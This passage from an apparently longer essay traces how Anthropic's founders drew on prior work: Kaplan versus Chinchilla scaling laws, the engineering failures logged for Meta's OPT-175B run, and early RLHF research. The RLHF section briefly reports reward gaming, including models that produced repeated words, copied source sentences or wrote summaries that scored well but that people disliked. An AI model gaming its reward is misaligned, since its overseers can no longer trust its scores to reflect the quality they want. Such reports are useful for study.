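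With 122 repeats, the losses followed the usual power law up to about 100 million parameters and then rose above it, which revealed the problem. Extending the pattern to GPT-3's size suggested that even a second pass through the data could hurt performance, although the researchers thought the real damage would be smaller because large models train on more than 100 billion tokens. Askell and colleagues had avoided this risk in Anthropic's 2021 models by not repeating any text. This is probably the best published example of Anthropic's founders improving on their own earlier practice.

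### Where the inherited rule was wrong

Two months before the study of repeated data, DeepMind had shown that Kaplan's advice on dividing up compute was badly off. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best division in three ways. First they took the lowest loss at each level of compute from a large set of training curves. They then fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of many sizes with each, and looked for the bottom of the resulting valley. Finally, they fitted a formula to all the results:

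L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict text with certainty. The other two terms are the added loss from having too few parameters and too few tokens. Substituting D = C/(6N) and minimizing L gives the best model size, which satisfies αA/N^α = βB/D^β and therefore grows as C^(β/(α+β)). If α and β are about equal, the exponent is about one half.

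The three methods gave exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, against Kaplan's 0.73. With an exponent of 0.50, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 3.2 times as large, rather than 5.4 times, and train it on about 3.2 times as much text. With a thousand times the compute, Kaplan's rule gives a model 155 times as large, while DeepMind's gives one 32 times as large.

DeepMind tested the new rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6%, Gopher 60.0% and GPT-3 43.9%. Chinchilla also cost much less to run than Gopher because it was a quarter of the size. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged that a single pair of models is limited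 evidence for a law about all sizes, but the difference was large and was in the direction they had predicted.

The next table applies both fits to three real budgets. The figures for Kaplan's rule are ranges because they depend on the batch size.

| Model | Compute (FLOP) | What the developer trained | Best size, Kaplan | Best size, Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2021 | 1.2 × 10²³ | 52 billion parameters, 400 billion tokens | 150–260 billion | about 30 billion, with 700 billion tokens |
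| GPT-3, 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 175 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens | 310–520 billion | about 50 billion, with 1.1 trillion tokens |
| Gopher, 2021 | 5.8 × 10²³ | 280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens | 480–800 billion | 67 billion, with 1.5 trillion tokens |

GPT-3 was about three and a half times the optimal size for its training compute, Gopher about four times, and Anthropic's model less than twice. Three months before DeepMind published its results, Anthropic had trained a model at most a third of the size recommended by the formula of Kaplan and McCandlish, who worked there.

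Anthropic may have privately found the mistake, but there are more ordinary explanations for its smaller model. Kaplan and colleagues had already written that a smaller model makes sense if the developer counts the cost of using it, and Anthropic wanted people to have many conversations with its model. Memory may also have mattered, since a young company would have found it much easier to fit 52 billion parameters on its processors than 200 billion.

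The error spread through the rest of the field. Hoffmann and colleagues list Jurassic-1, from the Israeli company AI21 Labs, at 178 billion parameters and a Microsoft and Nvidia model at 530 billion, both trained on about as much text as GPT-3. The scaling-law paper was public, so anyone could copy its mistake. Having its authors on staff did not in itself protect Anthropic, but the company lost little by the error and corrected it quickly. Hernandez and colleagues cited the DeepMind result within two months. When Amodei explained scaling laws to an investor in 2023 (Amodei and Midha), he gave DeepMind's rule that size and data should each grow with the square root of compute.

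### Why the two teams disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the learning rate schedule may have tilted Kaplan's result towards large models. Developers usually lower the learning rate gradually during a run, and a model does best if the rate reaches its low values just as training ends. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for all its models. Losses from partway through such a run are worse than a shorter schedule would have given, because the rate is still high. Short runs therefore seemed less useful than they were. DeepMind's team also noted that many of Kaplan's models had fewer than 100 million parameters.

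In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues reproduced Kaplan's result on two datasets, then got DeepMind's result after correcting three details. Gradually lowering the learning rate turned out not to be essential to getting DeepMind's result.

One of the three details was the compute used by the model's last layer, which turns its internal numbers into a probability for each possible token. Kaplan's team had left this out, which makes almost no difference for a large model but a big difference for a small one.

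The second detail was the warm-up, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from zero. Kaplan's team warmed up over 3,000 updates, or about 1.6 billion tokens. By DeepMind's rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 10 million parameters should finish training after 200 million tokens, before that warm-up would have ended. The third was that the best settings for the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, change with the size of the model.

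*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes most of the difference between the two laws to how Kaplan's team counted parameters. One of the team's smaller models had 2 layers and, by the team's count, about 390,000 parameters. That count left out the embedding table, which held another 6.4 million, 16 times as many. In GPT-3 the table is less than 1% of the total. Leaving it out makes small models look far smaller than they are, so the best model size seems to grow faster with compute than it does. In the paper, Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song simulated 20 models that followed DeepMind's formula exactly, in the size range Kaplan's team had used, and counted their parameters Kaplan's way. The fitted exponent was close to 0.73.

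The simulation shows that the counting and the small models alone could have produced the whole gap. Porian and colleagues, who trained real models, found that warm-up and tuning also contributed. The two accounts differ on how much each cause mattered, but in both, DeepMind's rule was the better guide for large models and the gap came from details that had looked harmless.

DeepMind had also made mistakes. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data behind DeepMind's third method from the published graphs. They found that the fitting software had stopped too early, and that the stated margins of error were so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 experiments, while DeepMind had probably run fewer than 500. The corrected fit agreed with the other two methods, so the main conclusion still held.

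### How developers use scaling laws now

DeepMind's rule gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but it doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards. A company with many millions of users saves money overall by training a smaller model on far more data than the rule recommends. Meta trained the smaller version of Llama 3, released in April 2024 with 8 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens. That is almost 1,900 tokens per parameter, compared with the 20 that DeepMind's rule recommends. The leading American laboratories no longer publish such figures for their best models, so most of what outsiders know about current practice comes from open models and academic papers.

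Models now train on so much text that developers can run short of good new material, which makes the effect of repeating data, studied by Hernandez and colleagues in 2022, a more pressing question. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) offers a formula in which repeated tokens still help the model learn but also add a penalty for overfitting. The penalty grows faster than the number of repeats and is steeper for large models and small collections of text. A developer can use the formula to decide whether to go through the data again or train a smaller model.

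Other recent work examines how to choose the small runs. If a team always gives its test models the same number of tokens per parameter, it can't separate the effect of size from the effect of data. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports that when formulas fitted to such runs were used to predict runs with other ratios, DeepMind's explained 78% of the variation on average and Kaplan's only 50%. The problem matters more now that developers train so far from the 20-to-1 ratio.

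Kaplan's work has not disappeared entirely. He and his colleagues had combined size and data in a single formula:

L(N, D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D

N_c and D_c are fitted constants, and α_N and α_D are the exponents for size and data. In this formula the effect of more text depends on the size of the model, while DeepMind's formula adds separate penalties for size and data. *Skaling* (2026) combines Kaplan's way of linking size and data with DeepMind's exponents. On one large set of training runs, its prediction error for models larger than those in the fit was about a third as large as with DeepMind's formula. The improvement was slight for the runs furthest from the fitted range.

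### Conviction and experimental skill

By the end of 2020, competitors could read all the formulas that the founders knew, but they may have lacked confidence that the scaling trend would continue. Amodei had long believed it would. In 2017, before OpenAI had trained the first GPT model, he wrote an internal essay called *Big Blob of Compute*. The public has not seen the essay, but in later interviews he has said it argued that clever techniques matter much less than a few basic ingredients, such as compute, the amount and quality of data, the length of training, and a goal that a model can keep getting better at.

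Amodei told Midha that GPT-2 convinced him. In 2019, the model could pick up the task of translating English to French from five examples, although its translations were terrible, hardly better than looking up each word in a dictionary. Some people saw a bad translator, but Amodei and his colleagues saw a model that had worked out the task, and they thought a larger one would do it well.

Tom Brown has recalled being struck that the trend held over 12 orders of magnitude. The published range is about ten, since Kaplan and colleagues reported eight for compute and GPT-3 added about two. Brown was also less sure at the time, when he gave the trend a 60% chance of holding for GPT-3. Founders of a successful company have reason to remember their early bets as bolder and clearer than they were. Still, Amodei's group acted on the belief that the trend would continue, first at OpenAI and then by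 raising money for a company whose whole plan depended on it.

The idea wasn't unique to them. Researchers at Baidu, the Chinese company where Amodei had once worked on speech recognition, published smooth scaling trends for translation and speech in 2017. Belief in scaling spread quickly after GPT-3 appeared. Ganguli and colleagues found that many similar models followed about a year later, from companies in Israel, China, South Korea, Britain and the United States. By then, believing in scaling can't have been much of an advantage. It probably mattered most in the first half of 2021, when Anthropic had to decide what to build and persuade investors to fund it.

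Skill in running the experiments would have stayed useful longer. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that researchers often leave out details others would need to repeat the work, and that reasonable-looking choices can change the conclusion. The survey could not offer a set of steps that guarantees a good fit. People learn this skill by doing the work and seeing it go wrong, and Anthropic's founders had done more of this work on language models than almost anyone.

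But the dispute over the exponent is a reason not to overstate their skill. Kaplan and McCandlish were as experienced as anyone in the field, yet their warm-up period and their way of counting parameters led them to the wrong rule. A little over two years later, researchers at DeepMind found a better one by using a lot of compute to train hundreds of models. OpenAI also kept using the method. It said in its 2023 report on GPT-4 that it had predicted the model's final loss from runs that used at most one ten-thousandth of the compute.

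## The engineering experience of large training runs

A scaling law predicts the loss of a training run that works as intended. For that, a developer has to keep hundreds or thousands of chips synchronized on one calculation for weeks. A fault in a single chip, in the code or in the training text can stop the run or spoil it without any obvious sign. Brown and colleagues described this part of GPT-3's training in one paragraph and a short appendix.

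Meta has published far more about a run of the same size. At the end of 2021 it trained OPT-175B, designed to roughly match GPT-3. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports the failures along with the results. Meta also released the team's 114-page logbook to help other researchers build on the work, according to *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (Meta AI).

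Susan Zhang, the paper's first author, told a workshop that five engineers had about 1,000 GPUs for three months. According to the notes Teague (2022) published as *Has It Trained Yet*, the engineers expected training to take 33 days, which left them about two months to prepare.

The Meta team was already experienced. Meta had released an ordinary 13-billion-parameter model and a much larger one that used only a fraction of its parameters for each token, and Zhang had worked on OpenAI's system for playing Dota 2. But going from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters was new to Meta, and the logbook records what a capable team had to learn to do it.

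### Preparing the text

Most web text makes poor training material. Brown and colleagues started with monthly snapshots, from 2016 to 2019, of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They trained a small program to recognise text that resembled their better sources, such as Wikipedia and books, and kept mainly the pages that scored well. They also removed near-duplicate documents. Common Crawl made up 60% of the final mix, and web pages that Reddit users had linked to made up 22%.

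A reader could copy that recipe but could not tell which parts mattered, because Brown and colleagues did not release the filtered text or report experiments comparing different mixes. Someone who had tried several mixes would have known which to avoid.

Meta's team had to find out for itself which data caused problems. It drew on public collections, including the Pile, a large open dataset that it found was full of duplicates. It also trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on parts of the Pile and left out the parts that made the gradients jump. The final collection held about 180 billion tokens, so a run of 300 billion tokens went through the text about 1.7 times.

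These small trials used little compute. *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a course chapter that quotes the logbook, reports that such runs exposed serious problems with the dataset before the month-long run began.

### Splitting the model across chips

Training takes much more memory than storing the finished model. With the usual method, each parameter needs about 16 bytes: 2 for a working copy, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more exact copy and 8 for two running averages that the optimiser keeps. For a model of GPT-3's size:

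175 billion × 16 bytes = 2.8 terabytes

OpenAI used Nvidia's V100 chips, which had at most 32 gigabytes of memory each. It would have needed 88 of them just to hold these numbers, before counting the intermediate results of the calculation.

Engineers can divide the work in several ways, and usually combine them:

- **Data parallelism:** each group of chips works on a different part of the batch with its own copy of the model, and the groups then average their gradients.
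- **Tensor parallelism:** several chips share each matrix multiplication. They have to exchange results many times per update, so they need very fast connections.
- **Pipeline parallelism:** different chips hold different layers, and the data passes from one to the next as on an assembly line.

An assembly line stands partly empty at the start and end of each batch. If it has p stages and the engineers cut the batch into m pieces, the idle share of the time is:

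idle share = (p − 1) / (m + p − 1)

With 8 stages and 8 pieces, the chips are idle 47% of the time. With 64 pieces, this falls to 10%. But smaller pieces can make each chip less efficient, so engineers have to find a balance by measuring.

For GPT-3, Brown and colleagues combined tensor and pipeline parallelism. They did not report how many chips shared each part of the model, how many they used in total, how long the run took, or what fraction of the chips' top speed they reached. OpenAI also never released the software. In *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, Cottier (2022) argues that other researchers had to spend time working out what was missing.

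Meta reported that it trained on 992 of Nvidia's newer A100 chips, which reached up to 147 trillion operations a second each, or 47% of their theoretical maximum. That rate includes work the chips did twice, because the software saved memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them. Lockwood, in *OPT-175B*, gives the run's total as 4.3 × 10²³ operations, while the standard 6ND estimate is 3.15 × 10²³, and the repeated work accounts for most of the difference. Excluding that work, the chips ran at about 35% of their maximum.

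The team also lost some of its early runs to a bug in its tensor-parallel code. The code did not compute what the engineers thought it did, so their comparisons of different settings were of little use. An experienced team might first have run a tiny model both on one chip and split across several, and checked that the outputs matched. The course chapter recommends tests of this kind.

Experience doesn't always prevent the mistake. In a 2025 guide, the AI company Hugging Face described restarting the training of a 3-billion-parameter model after a trillion tokens because a tensor-parallelism bug had initialized different slices of the model with the same random numbers.

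### When the loss jumps

In a healthy run, the loss falls quickly at first and then slowly. Sometimes the loss suddenly rises instead. It may come back down within hours or keep climbing until the model is useless. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" doesn't report whether the loss rose like this while GPT-3 was training.

It happened repeatedly to OPT-175B, partly because Meta used FP16, a 16-bit number format that can't hold anything above 65,504 and rounds very small numbers to zero. Many gradients are that small, so the software multiplies the loss by a large factor before calculating the gradients, then divides them by the same factor. If a gradient becomes too big for the format, the software skips that update and reduces the factor.

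Zhang and colleagues noticed that when the loss diverged, this factor tended to crash towards zero and the numbers in the model's last layer rose sharply. They learned to restart with a lower learning rate from a copy saved before the divergence, when the factor was still at least 1. Early in the run they also tightened the limit on gradient size. They tried a simpler optimiser, but it did not help and they soon changed back.

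The A100 also supports bfloat16, a 16-bit format that covers a far larger range with fewer digits and normally needs no such factor. Zhang told the workshop that not using it had been an oversight. An experienced team might well have chosen it, but they could not have learned to do so from training GPT-3, which ran on V100s that don't support the format. Google's engineers knew bfloat16 from their own chips, TPUs, and Tom Brown's team had used TPUs before it moved GPT-3 to GPUs.

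The learning rate is a clearer case. Brown and colleagues had published GPT-3's peak learning rate, 0.00006, and advised that larger models need smaller ones. Meta set the peak for OPT-175B at 0.00012, which was twice as high and also above the 0.00008 it used for its own 66-billion-parameter model. It had to lower the rate during the run. Someone who had watched GPT-3 train would probably have been more cautious. But the 66-billion-parameter model was even less stable, according to Teague's notes, so the high learning rate can't have been the only problem.

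Google had more experience but still had to improvise. While training PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, its engineers found that jumps in the loss seemed to follow particular batches of text. They went back to an earlier copy of the model and skipped a few batches, which worked, though nobody could say exactly why. Google's paper on PaLM reports that the same batches did no harm when the engineers used them at a different stage of training.

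### Broken hardware

A run on a thousand chips normally stops when one of them fails, because the others need its results to continue. The engineers then replace the faulty machine and restart from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and the optimiser's state. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the GPT-3 paper, mentions no hardware failures.

Meta's team restarted the run by hand at least 35 times in two months and replaced over 100 hosts, the servers that hold the GPUs. At eight GPUs to a server, the run used only 124 servers at a time. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the run restarted automatically at least 70 more times. In the logbook, the engineers warned each other that idle machines cost $2,500 an hour.

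The choice of when to save depends on how often machines fail. Saving too often wastes time, and saving too rarely means losing more work at each failure. Engineers have long used an approximate rule for the best interval:

interval = √(2 × time to save × average time between failures)

Meta's run had a hardware failure about every 13 or 14 hours. If saving a checkpoint took five minutes, the best interval between checkpoints would have been about an hour and a half.

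The run lasted from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022, but only 33 or 34 days' worth of computing went into the finished model. Lockwood estimates that between 52% and 59% of the time was productive. Failures, restarts and repeated work took up the rest.

An experienced team would still have had broken chips, but it could have kept spare machines ready from the start, which Meta's team learned to do as it went along, and could have automated more of the testing and replacement. Meta later automated more of this work. When it trained the largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 chips in 2024, it had 419 failures in 54 days, or about one every three hours, according to a talk published on sam.onl (2026). Automatic systems dealt with 99% of them.

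Inexperience explains only part of the trouble with OPT-175B. Meta trained it on machines rented from Microsoft's cloud, which seem to have been much less reliable than those it later used for Llama 3. The OPT-175B run had a hardware failure for roughly every 570 days of work by a single chip, compared with one for about every 2,100 in the Llama 3 run.

### Telling a result from a bug

A mistake that makes a run's results look misleadingly good is worse than one that stops the run, because it is harder to notice. For example, if a bug gives the model information about the tokens it is supposed to predict, its loss will be very low, but it will write badly because it won't have that information when it generates text.

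In *Notes on pretraining parallelisms and failed training runs*, Dwarkesh names this leak as one of two main reasons runs fail. The other is bias, meaning small errors that push in the same direction and add up, whereas random errors would mostly cancel out.

Brown and colleagues tried to remove test questions from GPT-3's training text by cutting 13-word passages that also appeared in a test. A bug in the filter made it miss some of the overlaps, particularly in long documents such as books. This made some of GPT-3's results doubtful, since a model that has already read the answers will score too well.

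Since retraining would have cost too much, the GPT-3 researchers tried to measure how much the overlap between test questions and training text had affected the model's scores. For each test, they removed every question that overlapped with the training text and compared the score on the remaining questions with the original score. Usually it hardly changed. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, they flagged 29% of the questions, and the score on the others was 3 percentage points lower, so they marked the result with an asterisk. They left out several tests because the training data contained almost all of their text.

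This is one of the most candid parts of the GPT-3 paper, but it covers only a bug that the team didn't catch in time. The paper doesn't describe the bugs that the team did catch, or how, which would have been more useful to somebody building a training system. Several of the people who knew these details, such as Brown and Mann, were at Anthropic in 2021.

Even very experienced teams can take a long time to find such faults. Lockwood's *GPT-4.5* discusses OpenAI's account of training the model of that name, which the company released in 2025. Early in the run, performance was far below the prediction, but it improved sharply once the engineers fixed several problems.

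### Anthropic's first training system

Anthropic's founders had to build all this again without OpenAI's code. "We had seven co-founders", Tom Brown recalled in *Anthropic Co-founder* (2025), an interview with the American start-up investor Y Combinator. It was the middle of the pandemic, OpenAI had a billion dollars, and the founders did not know whether they would ever make a product.

Brown had rebuilt a training system before, since the move from TPUs to GPUs was an important part of his engineering work on GPT-3. The two kinds of chip need different software and different ways of dividing up a model, so he had already seen which parts of the work carry over and which must be redone.

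Nicholas Joseph left OpenAI with the founders and now runs pretraining at Anthropic. In Y Combinator's *Anthropic Head of Pretraining on Scaling Laws* (2025), he explains that Anthropic wrote its own software for distributing training over many chips. It rented the chips from a cloud provider, and its engineers had to work out how the provider had arranged them in the data centre.

The layout matters because chips that are far apart exchange data more slowly. If two chips that share a matrix multiplication are in different parts of the building, all the others may have to wait for them. The GPT-3 paper does not cover this problem, and experience with GPT-3 would have helped only in part, because Microsoft supplied OpenAI's cluster and the people who had tuned it did not go to Anthropic.

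Mann has talked in public mostly about safety and products, so the credits in Anthropic's papers are better evidence of what he did. The company's 2022 papers credit much of the technical staff with work on the training system and name Mann and Tom Henighan among the core contributors. They also name Nelson Elhage, an engineer who had never worked at OpenAI, so some of the skill came from outside OpenAI from early on.

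The founders' experience also had gaps. Training GPT-3 had not taught them how to run a model for customers. Anthropic had an early version of Claude running in the chat program Slack by mid-2022 but held back a public release, partly because it was uncertain about the effect on society. Another reason, according to Y Combinator's interview with Brown, was that its systems for running the model for customers were not ready.

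By May 2024 Joseph managed more than 40 people (Wiblin, 2024). Even if all 13 or 14 people in the original group that left OpenAI had worked for him, about two-thirds of his team would have come from elsewhere or joined later.

The available evidence doesn't show whether experience made Anthropic's 2021 training runs smoother than OPT-175B's. Anthropic has never published a training log, its published results don't show how often a run crashed, and what Brown and Joseph remembered in 2025 can't replace a log. Even if the runs were smoother, model size could be the reason. Anthropic's largest model that year had 52 billion parameters, less than a third as many as OPT-175B, and smaller models are usually easier to keep stable.

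### Open code and later guides

An outsider in 2021 could also build on code that others had released. Nvidia had released Megatron-LM, its code for tensor parallelism, in September 2019, and Microsoft had released DeepSpeed, which reduces the memory each chip needs, in 2020. Cottier quotes a graduate student who had reproduced GPT-2 and thought that, with Megatron-LM and enough money, "a high school student could do it." Cottier thinks much the same was true of GPT-3 once Nvidia and its partners had extended the code.

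That extension, released in April 2021, combined the three ways of splitting a model and worked on thousands of GPUs. Anthropic was then a few months old and already needed a training system, so the best open code came slightly late for it. A company that started a year later could have avoided much of the work of building its own system.

Many developers used Megatron-LM, including Meta for OPT-175B and AI21 Labs for Jurassic-1. EleutherAI, a group of volunteer researchers, combined it with DeepSpeed in its own open code, GPT-NeoX, and released a 20-billion-parameter model in February 2022, using computing donated by a cloud company. Sid Black, one of the main contributors, told Cottier that the two tools were frustrating and slow to work with, but that Megatron-LM was "really fast".

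Meta's run suggests that open code replaced part of the founders' experience, but that engineers still had to choose the learning rate and number format and decide when to give up on a run. Moving to a newer version of Megatron during the run made training faster and somewhat more stable. But the team made about ten false starts in the first month, even with Megatron-LM and GPT-3's published settings.

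Good engineers could still improve on Megatron-LM. In slides, Jiang (2024) compared it with a training system from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, on a model of GPT-3's size. ByteDance's paper reports that its system was about a third faster, on more than 12,000 GPUs. That skill would have helped anyone with a fixed budget, but a slower run can still produce a good model.

Detailed accounts of how to run such training took longer to appear. In 2021, people mostly learned the practical details from a colleague or from a failed run. When the start-up Imbue released its notes and tools in 2024, the podcast post *State of the Art* called them perhaps the first material of that depth since OPT-175B. Much more is available now. Argonne National Laboratory's *Pretraining LLMs* (2026), a set of course slides, recommends turning the text into tokens once and reusing them, keeping the same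 mix of sources in every batch, and expecting machines to fail. It also warns that the way documents are packed together changes the loss.

A team could not learn everything about large training runs by reading. Zhang told the workshop that many of the hardest problems were difficult to reproduce at a smaller scale, so a team could practise on them only by paying for a large run. The best settings also differed between V100 and A100 chips, so even people who had worked on GPT-3 needed to correct some of their instincts.

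Meta's figures allow a rough estimate of what experience was worth. Three months at $2,500 an hour comes to about $5.5 million, and 33 days of perfect training would have cost about $2 million. Inexperience, unreliable machines and ordinary preparation together added at most the difference, about $3.5 million in computing and two months. An experienced team would have saved only part of that, and the money is small compared with the $500 million that Dario Amodei reportedly thought Anthropic would need to get started.

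But for a company in a hurry, two months on every large run would add up. The estimate also assumes that the run ends with a sound model. If a team trains for a month and never notices a fault, it loses the whole run and may draw the wrong conclusions from it. The founders' experience probably helped most with faults like this.

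## Training models on human feedback

Even a flawless pretraining run produces only a model that continues text. Given a question, the model may answer it or add more questions, because the web is full of lists of questions. Turning it into an assistant takes further training, which both OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2022 with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Two of Anthropic's founders, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, had worked on the method since 2017, three years before GPT-3.

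### How RLHF works

In reinforcement learning, a program tries something, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself to get higher rewards. In a computer game, the score can serve as the reward. An email has no built-in score for helpfulness, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) creates one from people's judgements.

Researchers begin by collecting comparisons, in which the model writes two answers to the same request and a person picks the better one. Numerical ratings work badly in practice, even though they seem to provide more information. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes an early version in which people rated text from 1 to 10. Two good raters often used the scale differently, and their ratings drifted as the model changed.

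The researchers then train a preference model, usually a copy of the language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number. This number, r, is the answer's score. The scores have to predict people's choices by this formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The formula depends only on the difference between the scores. If they are equal, A has a 50% chance. A one-point lead raises that to 73%, and a two-point lead to 88%. Chess ratings work in much the same way.

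Suppose a user asks for a polite email turning down an invitation. Answer A is friendly, answer B is curt, and the preference model scores them 2 and 1, which means it predicts a 73% chance that a person will choose A. As in pretraining, the loss depends on the probability the model assigned to the actual choice. The loss is 0.31 if the person chooses A and 1.31 if they choose B. If the person chooses B, training lowers A's score and raises B's. After thousands of comparisons, the scores predict people's choices fairly well.

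Finally, the language model practises writing answers and the preference model scores them. Training makes high-scoring answers more probable, but with a penalty for moving away from the original model:

reward = r − β × ln(new probability of the answer / original probability)

The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. To continue the example, suppose that A and B are the only possible answers, that the original model writes A 20% of the time, and that β is 0.5. The average results are:

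| How often the model writes A | Average score | Average penalty | Score minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (the original model) | 1.20 | 0 | 1.20 |
| 65% | 1.65 | 0.24 | 1.41 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 0.80 | 1.20 |

The best choice is to write A about 65% of the time. If β were 0.1, it would be best to write A almost always.

The penalty is there because a preference model is reliable only for text like its training text. Without the penalty, the language model can learn to produce strange answers that happen to score well. When Ziegler's team removed the penalty while training a model to write cheerful stories, the model produced strings of repeated words, such as "easily easily easily".

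### The work at OpenAI

Researchers had been teaching programs from human ratings for years, but only on simple tasks. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind made the idea work with modern neural networks. They trained simulated robots and programs that played Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and took three to five seconds to choose the better one.

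On the robot tasks, training on 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. One simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, without anyone writing a formula for a backflip. But people had to keep making comparisons throughout training. When the team collected them only at the start, one program learned to avoid losing points at the tennis-like game Pong but not to score any, so rallies could go on forever.

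Amodei told the investor Anjney Midha in 2023 that he was "one of the coinventors" of RLHF. The claim is fair if it refers to the version for large neural networks. Christiano and colleagues cite a long list of earlier work and write that their main contribution was to scale the approach up.

In 2019 Ziegler's team, which included Amodei, Brown and Paul Christiano, applied the method to GPT-2. Five thousand comparisons were enough to teach the 774-million-parameter version to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. People preferred its text to the original model's at least 86% of the time.

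Summaries went less well. After 60,000 comparisons, the model mostly copied whole sentences from the text it was supposed to summarise, which was not what the researchers wanted. But the hired labellers rewarded copying, and they preferred the model's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that, to work quickly, the labellers were checking whether a summary copied the text, since a copied sentence is usually accurate.

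A bug introduced by a code change reversed the sign of both the reward and the penalty, so training pushed the model towards the lowest possible score while its text stayed fluent. The team had instructed labellers to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the model soon produced only that kind of text. The researchers were asleep at the time and discovered the problem when training had finished.

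In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues fixed the problem with the labellers. They collected comparisons in large batches instead of continuously, trained the labellers carefully, answered their questions in a shared chat room and kept checking their choices. The labellers then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other.

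People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human summaries. But the training was slow and expensive. The comparisons took thousands of hours of labellers' time, and the reinforcement learning for a 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days.

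Stiennon and colleagues also found that as they trained harder for a high score from the preference model, the summaries improved at first and then got worse, even though the scores kept rising. Eventually people tended to dislike the summaries that the preference model scored highest.

OpenAI documented its work on human feedback better than the engineering of GPT-3. Ziegler's team published some of its code and a section on its mistakes, including the bug, and Stiennon's team released 64,832 comparisons. In 2020, an outsider could read why collecting comparisons continuously was a bad idea.

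### Who took the experience to Anthropic

Fourteen people wrote these three papers, and only Amodei and Brown were at Anthropic in 2021. Christiano, who had led the 2020 team, left to start the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. Daniel Ziegler went to Redwood Research, another non-profit, and Nisan Stiennon did not join Anthropic either. Geoffrey Irving had already moved to DeepMind, where Shane Legg and Miljan Martic also worked.

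Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu, Ryan Lowe, Chelsea Voss and Alec Radford stayed at OpenAI. Jan Leike, who was at DeepMind in 2017, joined OpenAI in January 2021, as Anthropic's founders were leaving.

Anthropic therefore got a much smaller share of the people who knew RLHF than of the scaling-laws authors, half of whom moved. Those who moved had also been further from the daily work on RLHF. The 2020 paper names seven of its nine authors as the project team, leaving out Amodei and Radford. It thanks Brown and Ben Mann, among others, for training and evaluating the models that the team started from. Brown had been closer to the work in 2017 and 2019, but most of the people who had trained the labellers and debugged the 2020 runs were still at OpenAI.

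Anthropic's founders brought with them a strong belief that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) mattered. In *Building Anthropic*, a conversation filmed by the company, one co-founder recalls that RLHF "was the whole reason for scaling these models up", because earlier models weren't clever enough for it. Anthropic sells itself on safety, so it has an interest in this account. But the account has some support from the time, since Brown and colleagues' GPT-3 paper named learning goals from humans as a promising next step.

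### Anthropic's first experiments

Anthropic started with simpler methods. In 2021 Askell and colleagues tried showing the model how to behave through examples. Catherine Olsson and Jared Kaplan wrote 14 imaginary conversations, about 4,600 words in total, in which an assistant was always polite and helpful. The team put these in front of whatever the user typed, and the model continued in the same manner. It often avoided harmful requests too, although none of the conversations showed the assistant refusing one.

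Including the conversations in the prompt made small models worse at writing code, but it made the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters better. To avoid including them every time, the team developed a method they called context distillation, in which they trained a copy of the model to give the same probabilities without the conversations as the original gave with them.

They then used nine tasks to test learning from comparisons against the simplest alternative, imitation learning, in which the model only copies good examples. Learning from comparisons worked much better on the three tasks where answers can be better or worse by degrees, such as summarization, but helped little on the six where an answer is either right or wrong, such as writing code that passes its tests. For summarization, the team used comparisons that OpenAI had publicly released.

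Comparisons are expensive, so Askell's team also looked for free ones on the web. Users of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange vote on answers, Reddit users vote on comments, and Wikipedia editors undo vandalism. Each of these actions in effect chooses one text over another. The team trained preference models on millions of such pairs before training them on data for a specific task. When only 500 pairs from the task itself were available, this early training clearly helped models with more than about a billion parameters. This saved money for a new company with no labelling operation.

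Yuntao Bai and Anna Chen, neither of whom had co-written the OpenAI papers, ran most of the experiments on preferences. Anthropic was already relying on people who had learned the method elsewhere or on the job.

### A helpful and harmless assistant

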